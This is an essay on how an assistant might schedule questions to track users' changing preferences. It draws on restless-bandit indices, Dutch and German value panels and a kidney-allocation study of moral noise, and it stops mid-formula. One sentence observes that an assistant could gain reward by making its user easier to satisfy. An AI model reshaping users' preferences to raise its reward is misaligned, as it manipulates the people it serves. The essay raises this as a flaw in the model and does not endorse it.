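Suppose an assistant writes a weekly news summary for a user who wants it either brief or detailed. Each week, this preference flips with probability 0.05, and the assistant knows this probability. The user never comments on the summaries, so the assistant can find out the current preference only by asking.

If the user confirms a preference for brief summaries, the assistant can be 95 per cent confident a week later that this is still true. After n weeks its confidence is

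½ + ½ · 0.9^n,

where 0.9 is the probability of persisting minus the probability of flipping. Confidence falls to about 0.67 after ten weeks and is close to 0.5 in the long run, when the old answer is no better than a coin toss. But it never drops below 0.5, so an assistant that doesn't ask again has no reason to stop writing brief summaries, even after several years.

After one week, asking raises the chance of getting that week's summary right from 0.95 to 1. After ten weeks, it raises the chance from 0.67 to 1 and also improves the summaries that follow. We can calculate the Whittle index by treating the user as a project whose state is the number of weeks since the last answer, where attending to the project means asking. The index is the penalty for asking, measured in successful summaries, that makes asking now exactly as good as waiting another week.

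If a question costs k successes, asking every n weeks yields an average of

½ + [5 · (1 − 0.9^n) − k] / n

successes a week. The index is the value of k at which intervals of n and n + 1 weeks do equally well, which works out as

W(n) = 5 · [1 − 0.9^n · (1 + 0.1n)].

The table also shows the index for a second user, whose preference flips with probability 0.2 each week.

| Weeks since last answer | Confidence, flip probability 0.05 | Whittle index, flip probability 0.05 | Whittle index, flip probability 0.2 |
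|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 1.51 | 1.21 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 3.18 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 4.85 | 1.25 |

If the drawback of asking a question equals the benefit of 1.5 successful summaries, the assistant should ask the first user every ten weeks indefinitely. Further answers can't improve its model of how the preference changes, because that model is already complete. They only replace information that has gone out of date, so the rate of exploration stays constant.

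Sometimes asking isn't worthwhile, however long the assistant has waited. Once the old answer has become useless, a new one raises expected successes by 0.5 in the first week, 0.45 in the second, 0.405 in the third and so on, for a total of 5. If asking means giving up more than that, the assistant should never ask. The limit is 1/(4f), where f is the probability of a flip. For the second user it is 1.25, so a question that means giving up 1.5 successes is worth asking the first user but not the second. If f is 0.5, an answer is useful only in the week the user gives it, so the limit is 0.5.

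Asking is worth even less when the assistant has a safe alternative. Suppose both users would accept a medium-length summary 90 per cent of the time, whatever their current preference. An answer from the first user then adds 0.1 successes in the first week, 0.05 in the second and 0.005 in the third. After that, the medium summary is the better choice again, so the answer adds 0.155 successes in total instead of 5.

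The index also helps when the assistant has two users but can ask only one question a week. If it last heard from both five weeks ago, it should ask the user who changes faster. After ten weeks, it should ask the one who changes more slowly, because by then it knows little about either and that user's answer will stay useful for longer. *Restless Multi-Process Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications to Self-Driving Microscopies* (2025) derives indices for a more complicated case, in which each option contains several independent processes, including two-state ones.

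### When the agent must learn the rules

A real assistant would have to estimate the flip probability. The accuracy of its estimate depends on what it can observe, and how good the results look depends on what they are compared with.

*Learning in A Changing World* (Liu, Liu and Zhao, 2010) was among the first papers to study restless bandits with unknown rules. Its agent sees only the options it plays, and it alternates between exploration and exploitation in longer and longer blocks. It plays each option many times in a row because a single observation reveals little about a changing option's long-run average reward. If the agent knows rough bounds on certain features of the process, its exploration and regret both grow only with the logarithm of time.

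However, Liu, Liu and Zhao measured regret only against the best fixed option. By this weaker standard, an assistant that always writes brief summaries would have no regret, yet be wrong half the time. They acknowledge the weakness and chose the standard because the true optimum is so hard to compute. They mention a parallel result that used the true optimum, but it covered only two or three options governed by identical two-state processes.

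*Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents UCWhittle, an algorithm that counts how often one state follows another and puts a confidence range around each estimated probability. It then calculates the indices from the most favourable probabilities within those ranges, so it rates options with little data more generously. Over T episodes, its regret relative to a Whittle index policy that uses the true probabilities grows roughly with √T, so the loss per episode approaches zero. The proof requires probabilities that never change, states that the agent can always see, and episodes that all start from the same state and last long enough to have some chance of reaching every other state.

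Wang and colleagues tested UCWhittle on a problem from maternal health. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and mothers, and phones some of them to encourage them to keep listening. The researchers built simulated groups from the records of 7,656 mothers in an earlier field study. Each simulated mother was either engaged or not, and in the main test the algorithm chose three out of eight to call in each round. UCWhittle had lower regret than the other learning methods and generally converged within 600 rounds. One of those other methods, which learned the value of each action by trial and error, did about as well as choosing at random.

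The simulation returned every mother to her initial state after 20 rounds, which an assistant cannot do with its user. If each round were a week, 600 rounds would take more than eleven years, and the probabilities would have to stay the same throughout.

In more recent work, the probabilities themselves can change. Shisher, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels*, estimate them from a sliding window of recent episodes and widen the confidence ranges to allow for drift within the window. If an option's probabilities change by at most V in total over T episodes, the window covers about (T/V)^(2/3) episodes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is of order T^(2/3) · V^(1/3), as with the variation budget. If the probabilities keep changing at a constant rate, the agent never finishes learning them either.

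In a test with signal-strength data from six mobile users, where the algorithm could serve one at a time, its regret was about 2,000, compared with 4,800 for UCWhittle. Adding a window of random length to UCWhittle barely helped. The guarantee assumes that the probabilities never jump, since the change in each episode is limited to an equal share of the total. It also assumes that every combination of state and action has some chance of occurring in each episode. As in UCWhittle, the agent sees the state of every option, including those it leaves alone. An assistant that could do this would know what each user wants without asking, which would remove most of the difficulty.

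*MARBLE* (Amiri, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2025) allows sudden changes. In its model, a hidden regime affects all the options and switches at random, as when an unseen event changes how every user responds to notifications. The algorithm quickly adjusts its estimates of the value of attending to an option and of leaving it alone, and more slowly adjusts the subsidy until the two values are equal. Amiri and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the correct Whittle indices for the average of all regimes, assuming that the options are independent and that the averaged problem is indexable, though the individual regimes need not be. The algorithm also needs a simulator that already reproduces the average behaviour of each option. In a simulation with 100 users and two regimes, it eventually earned nearly as much as a policy that used the correct indices from the start.

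Learning can finish in this model because the regimes recur in fixed proportions, so their average never changes. But that average may not fit any of the regimes. Suppose the preference for brief or detailed summaries flips with probability 0.01 a week in calm periods and 0.2 in turbulent ones, and that both kinds of period are long and equally common. The average is 0.105, which implies that a question can gain at most about 2.4 successes. The correct limit is 25 in calm periods and 1.25 in turbulent ones. An assistant relying on the average would skip worthwhile questions in calm periods and might ask questions in turbulent ones that lose more successes than they gain.

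### Why preferences are not separate projects

Whittle's model treats options as independent, but a person's preferences are often connected. A user who moves to a new job may want different summaries, replies and meeting times at once. An assistant that checks each of 20 preferences every ten weeks asks two questions a week. If all 20 always changed together, one question every ten weeks would be just as informative. More realistically, a surprising answer about one preference should lower the assistant's confidence in its other information about the same user, but separate indices don't account for this connection. MARBLE's shared regime links the options, but the algorithm averages over regimes and doesn't detect when one has changed.

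The model also requires a complete list of states in advance. In the example, the user can want only brief or detailed summaries, so the assistant gives zero probability to anything else. Suppose that each week there is a 1 per cent chance that the user permanently comes to prefer an audio version. After 100 weeks, the chance that this has happened is 63 per cent, but the assistant would still divide its confidence between brief and detailed. If it asked which of the two the user wanted, the user might well pick one. The designer could add audio to the list, but only after thinking of it. An open question such as "Is there anything you would like me to do differently?" could reveal the new preference, but the model has no state in which to record it.

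Preferences may not change with a constant probability either. In the two-state example, a user who has wanted brief summaries for three years is just as likely to switch next week as one who started wanting them last week. If long-held preferences are more stable, the assistant asks settled users too often and users who recently changed too rarely. Adding states could represent how long the user has held a preference, but the assistant would then have to estimate more probabilities from the same few answers.

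In Whittle's model, attending to a project can change it, and in the maternal-health problem the calls are meant to do that. An assistant that used the model this way could get more reward by making its user easier to satisfy, so it would need a different model of what counts as success.

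## A twelve-year Dutch panel and how much adult values change

The best schedule for checking depends on how fast preferences change, and the examples so far assumed a rate. Psychologists and sociologists have measured it by asking the same adults the same questions for as long as 26 years. Much of their evidence concerns values, the general principles that guide what a person wants across many situations, such as caring for others or being independent. Values probably change more slowly than a taste in e-mail drafts, so an agent is more likely to finish learning them.

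### Ten values and three kinds of stability

The usual framework comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten basic values and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, while values on opposite sides conflict. Nine of the ten fall into four groups:

- Openness to change covers self-direction and stimulation.
- Self-enhancement covers achievement and power.
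- Conservation, opposite openness, covers security, conformity and tradition.
- Self-transcendence, opposite self-enhancement, covers benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

Hedonism lies between openness and self-enhancement.

In Schwartz's theory, everyone holds all ten values to some degree, so people differ mainly in their priorities. Researchers therefore usually subtract each person's average rating from that person's scores. Otherwise, someone who rates everything highly would appear to value everything more than other people do.

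Stability can mean three things here. A person may keep the same ranking of their own values. There may be rank-order stability, in which people keep their positions relative to one another, so those who cared most about power in 2008 still care most about it in 2020. Or the average importance of a value may stay the same. One kind of stability can hold while another fails. For example, if everyone came to care more about security by the same amount, the average would rise but the rank order of people would not change. An assistant with one user mainly needs to know that user's own ranking of values.

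### What the Dutch and German panels found

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, measured all three in a panel drawn at random from the Dutch population register. They analysed 1,599 people who answered all seven values surveys between 2008 and 2020. The surveys covered every Schwartz value except tradition. The table gives two of the measures as correlations, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the old order does not help predict the new one.

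| Generation | People | Average age in 2008 | Own ranking, 2008 to 2020 | Rank order among people, 2008 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent generation | 285 | 68 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Baby boomers | 865 | 54 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Generation X | 343 | 37 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Millennials | 106 | 21 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Everyone | 1,599 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The correlations for people's own rankings are inflated because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings would agree to some extent. Correlating people's rank order on each value avoids this problem. These correlations averaged 0.53 between successive surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Self-direction was the most stable value over twelve years, at 0.48, and power the least, at 0.38.

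Average values changed mostly among the youngest participants. Millennials came to value benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security more, and stimulation and power less. Stimulation also became less important to Baby Boomers, but about a third as fast. The averages for hedonism, achievement and conformity stayed level in every generation.

The correlation of 0.34 for Millennials comes from only 106 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.50, a range that includes the figure for Baby boomers. The whole sample may also have been unusually stable. It included 24 per cent of the 6,700 people who answered in 2008 and was nearly four years older on average than that group. People whose lives are changing may also be more likely to drop out of a panel.

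In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) therefore went back to the same panel and included all 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 who had answered at least once by 2019. They also found that values changed fastest in early adulthood, but in their analysis the change continued into late adulthood. Benevolence and conformity, for example, gained importance among younger adults and lost it among older ones. The changes were slow. Universalism had the fastest average trend, at 0.02 standard deviations a year, or less than a quarter of a standard deviation over eleven years. Some differences between the two analyses may come from scoring. Leijen and colleagues measured hedonism by the importance of pleasure and a comfortable life, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu used only the comfortable life and found a slight rise in hedonism.

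This disagreement matters for older users, since an assistant could finish learning their values only if those values settle.

Two German panels cover longer periods. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 242 highly educated supporters of the peace movement from 1999 to 2017. They also analysed answers from 7,833 members of the general population between 1990 and 2016, although only 22 per cent gave answers spanning the whole period. Among the peace activists, correlations between surveys three and a half years apart ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. In the general population, stability grew with age. For conservation values, the correlation was 0.46 over two years when respondents were in their early twenties and 0.72 over four years when they were in their forties. Most of the change in averages came between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties.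 This result, from a much larger sample, supports the Dutch finding about young adults.

Over the whole period, the general population came to care more about conservation and self-transcendence and less about openness and self-enhancement. Part of the rise in conservation may come from that survey's questions, which measured it by how important people found a happy partnership and having children. Among the peace activists, openness declined slightly during their thirties and returned to its original level by their mid-forties, so an agent that had discarded its early evidence would have had to relearn that level.

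### How much of the movement is noise

The Dutch figures allow a rough separation of preference drift from noise. Noise lowers every correlation by the same factor, however far apart the surveys are, while drift lowers it more as the gap grows. Suppose that each answer is the sum of a slowly moving value and random noise. The correlation between answers given g years apart is then

r · s^g,

where r is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences in their values, and s is the correlation between a value and itself one year later. Successive surveys were two years apart on average, so r · s^2 is about 0.533, and r · s^12 is about 0.441. Dividing the second figure by the first gives s^10 = 0.827. This makes s about 0.98 and r about 0.55.

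By this calculation, 45 per cent of the variation in a single survey is noise, and people's underlying values hardly change from one year to the next. The last column of the table shows how much of the average squared change in people's answers comes from drift.

| Years between answers | Correlation of answers | Correlation of underlying values | Share of movement due to drift |
|---|---|---|---|
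| 1 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 10% |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 20% |

If someone's answer differs from last year's, almost all of the difference is probably noise. Even over twelve years, noise accounts for four-fifths of the change in answers, and it would take nearly 90 years for drift to contribute as much as noise.

These numbers are illustrative, not a published estimate. They are based on the assumptions that the noise in one survey is unrelated to the noise in the next, that its share stays constant, and that values drift at the same rate at every age. The last assumption is wrong, since young adults change faster. The calculation also averages over nine values and leaves out any shift that everyone shares, because such a shift does not affect rank order. It still fits the individual surveys well. Correlations averaged 0.541 for surveys one year apart,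 0.535 for two years and 0.525 for three, compared with 0.543, 0.533 and 0.523 from the formula.

Some of what the formula counts as noise may be real but temporary change. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite earlier research in which people repeated a values questionnaire after six weeks, with an average correlation of about 0.75. If that figure also held for the Dutch panel, the gap between 0.75 and 0.55 would mean that about a fifth of the variation comes from changes that last more than six weeks but fade within a year or so. These would reflect passing moods and circumstances rather than drift. Answers to some moral questions can change within days.

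The German results need the same caution. Among the peace activists, 42 to 45 per cent of the variation was between answers the same person gave at different dates. Smallenbroek and colleagues take this as evidence that values keep developing, but noise would produce such differences even in people whose values never changed. Individual trends over time explained only about 3 to 5.5 per cent of the variation.

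A correlation also does not show who is changing. A figure of 0.98 a year fits equally well whether everyone drifts slightly or 2 per cent of people a year adopt a completely unrelated position while the rest stay where they are. In the first case, an assistant can rely on any user's old answer for years. In the second, it will be right about most users and badly wrong about the rest, and it has to check to find out which are which.

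Under either description, old answers keep most of their usefulness on average. A person's answer today correlates at about 0.74 with their underlying value today, and their answer from five years ago still correlates with it at about 0.68. An assistant that keeps only the latest answer therefore discards good evidence, and would do better to average several. In the two-state model of the news summaries, a yearly correlation of 0.98 would correspond to a flip probability of about 1 per cent a year, compared with 5 per cent a week for the slower-changing of the two imagined users.

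All of this describes people before chatbots came into wide use, so it cannot show whether regular conversations with one shift a person's priorities.

### Settled dispositions and active updating

Sociologists have argued over whether adults change in lasting ways. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) set out two models of how someone answers the same question year after year. In the active updating model, a person adjusts their previous answer based on what has happened since, so changes last. In the settled dispositions model, a person may change their answer temporarily but returns to a baseline formed early in life.

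Kiley and Vaisey compared the models on 183 questions from the General Social Survey. Most of the questions concerned attitudes and behaviour, such as views on abortion or how often people went to church, and not Schwartz's values. Their equation predicts a person's third answer, y₃, from the first two:

y₃ = α + φβ · y₂ + (1 − φ)β · y₁.

Here α is a constant, β measures how consistently people answer, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. If dispositions are settled, both earlier answers predict the third equally well and φ is 0.5. If people update their dispositions, the more recent one predicts it better and φ rises towards 1.

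One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of those people (129) should have given the new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. The evidence for lasting change is therefore a difference of about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample. This question had a higher φ than three-quarters of the others.

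Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating on 75 of the 183 questions. Lasting change affected less than 1 per cent of respondents on most of the others, and no more than 5 per cent on any question. A later test by Vaisey and Kiley also mostly favoured a stable baseline. They point out that settled views can still change permanently if circumstances do, but that this seems rare and mostly confined to major public events.

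Changes lasted longer when something outside the person helped maintain them. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and someone who buys a gun still has it afterward. The highest φ was for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. It was 0.95 in the panel that spanned the handover from George W. Bush to Barack Obama, but only 0.57 in a panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. The wording of the question stayed the same during the handover, but the administration it referred to changed. An assistant can have the same problem if it learns that a user trusts "the finance team" and the team's members then leave.

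Four years may also be too short to detect slow drift. If values correlate at 0.98 from one year to the next and answers are as noisy as in the Dutch panel, φ should be about 0.53 for three surveys taken two years apart. In a sample of 2,000 people, chance alone could easily move φ that far from 0.5. The test would therefore usually classify such values as settled, even though their correlation falls to 0.80 after twelve years.

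Longer panels do show lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), by the sociologist Lersch, used 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six long-running panels in five countries. It found strong evidence that people change persistently as they move through life, and that the changes depend partly on their earlier experiences. But these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a good deal from year to year. Lersch proposes that early experience has a lasting effect, but that later transitions, such as becoming a parent, can still change what people think.

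*Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) tested whether six life events change people's political beliefs and preferences: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. It used 40 measures from four panels in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Keskintürk compared how people changed after an event with how others changed over the same period without it, so that a general shift in opinion would not be mistaken for an effect of the event. None of the six events had a substantive effect, whatever people's age at the time or their interest in politics.

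This weakens the case that life events reshape political beliefs, but it does not rule out gradual change from other causes. Politics may also be a special case. On the settled-dispositions view, people interpret events through loyalties they formed when young, so losing a job may not change their opinion of welfare policy. A preference for short meetings or early deliveries depends much more directly on a person's circumstances, so a new baby or a new job is still a sensible time for an assistant to ask about it again.

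Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue that the dispute arose because researchers asked whether people change rather than how much. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, they exclude noise and measure what share of the remaining variation comes from change within people. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, such change was common but generally small. It was less common among American college graduates than among Americans without a degree. Small, widespread change is a problem for a value learner because it is too slow to notice from one check to the next but can add up over decades.

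Broad scores can hide larger changes in narrower preferences. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) compared the values of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75. Setionago (2026) reports in *How your personal values change as you age* that Schwartz's four broad groups of values explained about 4 per cent of the variation in people's ages, while 20 specific questions explained about 12 per cent. Some of the specific answers rose with age while others fell, so they cancelled out in the broad scores. Within conformity, for example, older people attached more importance to respect but less to behaving properly.

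Each person answered only once, so the study cannot show whether people changed as they aged or the generations had always differed. The respondents had also chosen to take an online survey hosted by *TIME*, and many were young Americans. Even so, the cancelling shows that a stable score for a broad value does not guarantee that the specific preferences within it are stable. An assistant mostly deals with preferences far more specific than any of the 20 questions, so the figure of 0.98 a year may be much too high for them.

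### Populations that change faster than their members

Hedonism in the Dutch panel is a clear example of change through generational replacement. Millennials valued it most and the Silent generation least, but Leijen and colleagues found no change within any generation over twelve years. If that continues, Dutch society will become more hedonistic as the oldest generation dies, without any generation becoming more hedonistic. After allowing for age, Smallenbroek and Stanciu still found large differences between generations in hedonism, but few in other values.

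Similar trends in public opinion can also have different causes. American support for gay marriage and for legal marijuana both rose considerably in the early twenty-first century. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, at a time when leading politicians were doing the same. They found little individual change on marijuana, and concluded that most of the rise came from younger generations replacing older ones.

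A simple example shows how fast generational replacement can change a population's values. Suppose that adult life lasts 60 years, every age group is the same size, and 30 per cent of today's adults support some policy, compared with 80 per cent of the people who reach adulthood each year. If nobody changes their mind and death rates are the same whatever people's opinion, support grows by 50/60, or about 0.8, percentage points a year. After twelve years it reaches 40 per cent, although it is still 30 per cent among the survivors of the original group. Growth ends after 60 years, when support reaches 80 per cent. A single difference between generations therefore produces a limited amount of change, but support will keep changing if each new generation differs from the last.

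Changes on this scale appear in the World Values Survey, which interviews a new representative sample in each participating country every few years. Between 1981 and 2022, it collected answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. The countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 values questions asked throughout, especially those about tolerance and personal freedom. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality can be justified. High-income Western countries moved away from the rest of the world, while nearby countries became more alike. Most of the divergence happened in the earlier surveys. Because each survey interviews different people, these trends cannot show how much of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones and how much from people changing their minds.

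They do show that human values don't drift in a single direction that a global model could follow. Between the survey's first and most recent rounds in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. A developer who monitored only the average of the two countries would have seen it fall from 35.5 to 33.5 per cent, and might have concluded that little had changed.

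## A kidney-allocation study and the problem of telling change from noise

The Dutch surveys covered 1,599 people over twelve years, which made it possible to roughly separate drift from noise. But an assistant often has to interpret a change in one person's answers over a few days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often people change their answers over such short periods and looked for the reasons.

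Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants, years of life gained and past violent crimes. A session contained 60 of these choices and took about 22 minutes. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid responses in at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. 132 people completed all five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart on average, and the full set took a little over eight days.

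Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. In the two easiest, one patient had the advantage on seven of the eight features. In the next two, each patient had the advantage on two features and the other four were equal. In the two hardest, each patient had the advantage on four.

### Response stability

Response stability is the share of times a person gave their more common answer when shown the same comparison repeatedly. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so least often in the two easiest comparisons.

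Twenty per cent is a lot on this scale. A person who tossed a coin at each of six presentations would depart from their own majority answer about 34 per cent of the time. The figure is below 50 per cent because chance alone usually makes one answer more common than the other.

The measure also doesn't depend on the order of the answers. A person who chose A five times, changed their mind for good and then chose B five times has a stability of 0.5, and so does a person who alternated between A and B throughout. A learner should adopt the first person's new preference, but the second person may have no preference at all.

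Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable when a comparison was close by the person's own standards, when the person considered more features, and when they took longer to answer. They conclude that the instability is more than random noise. The first pattern is weak evidence for this, though, because small random noise would also reverse close choices more often than lopsided ones.

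Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in earlier, smaller work, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another, over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time in uncontroversial cases and about 86 to 88 per cent of the time in controversial ones. They took longer when they departed from it, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in one case, so haste is an unlikely explanation. Some may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case their answers could vary from day to day even if they were following a stable rule.

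Close calls are the most informative questions for a learner because they show where a person's priorities tip from one patient to the other, but people also answer them least reliably.

### Model stability

The second measure uses all 60 choices in a session. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, giving every feature a weight. They then had the models from two sessions predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is the models' agreement after a correction for chance:

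(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance would produce 50 per cent, model stability is 0.6.

Agreement between models was lower when more time separated the sessions. As in the Dutch panel, this pattern suggests some lasting change. But the correlation was only −0.12, so the time between sessions accounted for just over 1 per cent of the variation in the rankings.

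Some of the disagreement comes from fitting the models. Boerstler and colleagues invented a decider who always followed the same strict rule, then fitted a separate model to each session of its choices. In their larger study, those models agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs. Models of the same real person agreed on 80 per cent, and models of two different people on 73 per cent. On these figures, more than half of the apparent change within a person could be fitting error. Noisy answers would add to that error, because weights estimated from 60 inconsistent choices can be quite inaccurate.

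### Three mechanisms and what each would require

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure. People with stable answers usually had stable models too, so the two mixed groups were small.

| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Simple rules that became simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More complex rules that became simpler |
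| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Complex rules that hardly changed |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Complex rules with shifting weights |

The first mechanism is simplification. In both groups with stable answers, people came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. The data fit two explanations. People may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case a learner should prefer their earlier, more careful choices. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by making the choices, in which case the later ones are better evidence.

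People with unstable answers but stable models seem to have applied much the same complicated rule each time, with varying results. For this group, the learner should average over many answers or use a training method that tolerates some wrong ones. It could also show people where they had contradicted themselves.

The largest group had unstable answers and changing weights. If these people were still forming their preferences, the learner should keep asking and rely on what they eventually settle on. If they were answering partly at random, the learner has no reason to favor their latest choices. This group answered faster than the previous one, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total shift in the group's weights. However, that total adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so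 it can't fall and would rise even if the variation were random.

Keswani and colleagues distinguish "legitimate" changes, which an AI system should follow, from arbitrary ones caused by factors such as fatigue or inattention. Deciding which preferences deserve authority is a moral question, but the system also has to measure which kind of change has occurred, and it often can't do that from choices alone. Asking people for their reasons should help, though their accounts can differ from their behaviour. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the weights inferred from their choices was largest for people with stable answers, apparently because they reported using more features than they did.

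### How instability affected prediction

Unstable people's choices were harder to predict. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For GPT-2, an old and small language model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points, though its error rate was higher than the small networks' in every group. Keswani and colleagues report these differences as "5-16%", but the unit should be percentage points.

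A higher error rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has missed a change. If a person randomly departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time, a model with exactly the right rule will still be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

Errors that grow with time are better evidence of change. Among the people who were unstable on both measures, the networks' error rate rose by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of choices since training, depending on which session supplied the training data. The increase was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

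The study was too short to show whether any of these changes lasted. A mood or a reaction to troubling news can last eight days and then fade. People who reached the fifth session had also already made 240 similar choices, so practice in the experiment, rather than time, may have changed how they decided. Another session six months later would show whether they still used their simpler rules. Transplant doctors deciding about real patients might also behave differently from laypeople deciding about imaginary ones.

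### Forgetting too much and updating too slowly

A learner that can't tell drift from noise still has to choose how strongly to react to a surprising answer. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, start from a standard rule for this. The learner moves its estimate part of the way towards each new answer, and the fraction it moves is

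(w + v) / (w + v + s),

where w is its current uncertainty, v is how much it expects the true value to drift between answers, and s is how noisy it thinks the answers are (all three are variances). More drift calls for a larger step and more noise for a smaller one.

Suppose an assistant repeatedly asks someone how much weight waiting time deserves, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the answers typically miss the person's real view by 10 points. One learner is set up for a view that moves by about 7 points between answers, so it settles into moving its estimate 50 per cent of the way towards each new answer. Another is set up for moves of about half a point and settles at 5 per cent.

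| Learner | Typical error if the view never changes | Error left five answers after a lasting 20-point change |
|---|---|---|
| Expects drift, moves 50 per cent | 5.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Expects noise, moves 5 per cent | 1.6 points | 15.5 points |

The last column leaves out the noise in the new answers. If the view is fixed, the first learner forgets too much, so its estimate is only as accurate as an average of three answers, however many it receives. The second learner does as well as an average of 39 answers, but after a real change it needs about 14 to close half the gap between its estimate and the new view.

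The learner could instead estimate drift and noise by checking how similar neighbouring answers are, much as Vaisey and Kiley did with survey answers. Piray and Daw simulated learners that could detect only one of the two. When noise increased, a learner that ignored noise mistook it for drift and reacted more strongly, when it should have reacted less. People make a similar mistake. In an experiment in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants learned faster when outcomes were more changeable, as they should, but when outcomes changed little, extra noise also made them learn faster.

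A learner that sees a single unexpected action has no neighbouring answers to compare it with. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analyses records of what real users engaged with over time. In 77 per cent of the patterns, users kept returning to the same category, and only 1 per cent were short bursts of interest. But on the first day, a burst can look exactly like the start of a lasting preference, so a sensible learner would treat the new preference as possible until it had more evidence.

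Current assistants seem more prone to reacting too little. In Li and colleagues' HorizonBench test, most conversation histories expressed the new preference more often than the old one, but this had little effect on which one the models chose. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared models' behaviour with what people want from an assistant. When a preference was well established, 90 per cent of people's choices were replies that simply acted on it. When the evidence was unclear, 82 per cent were replies that asked a question, checked the old preference or offered alternatives. Eight language models mainly acted on the old preference in 59 per cent of the unclear cases. They picked a suitable reply from a list 82 per cent of the time (against 50 per cent by chance) but wrote one only 37 per cent of the time.

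### A person who is still learning

People's choices may also change while their goals stay fixed, because they are still learning how to achieve those goals. Someone new to a film service might try documentaries, comedies and thrillers before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. An observer could mistake the early variety for noise, or the later focus on thrillers for a change of taste.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer in this situation. A learner repeatedly chooses an action and experiences its reward, while a predictor sees the actions but not the rewards. Unlike the robot in Chan and colleagues' game, the predictor can't act. The true rewards never change. What the predictor can infer depends on how the learner learns, and the paper considers two possibilities.

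The first is a no-regret learner, whose average regret per round approaches zero. The predictor can easily find a good action in this case by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, following that guess over the whole run loses at most one unit of reward more than the limit on the learner's own regret. When the best action depends on the situation, the predictor can use the learner's latest action in each situation, which adds a loss of at most one unit per situation.

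But no method can recover the full set of rewards from every no-regret learner. The proof uses a learner who chooses the same action every time, such as a viewer who only watches thrillers. This viewer has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy all films equally. The viewing record is the same in both cases, so any estimate of the rewards must be substantially wrong in at least one of them. More observations don't help, and the total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This matters when the service runs out of thrillers, because the record gives no basis for choosing what to recommend instead.

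The second type is a Boltzmann-rational learner, who chooses better options more often but never entirely stops choosing worse ones. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(β × estimated reward),

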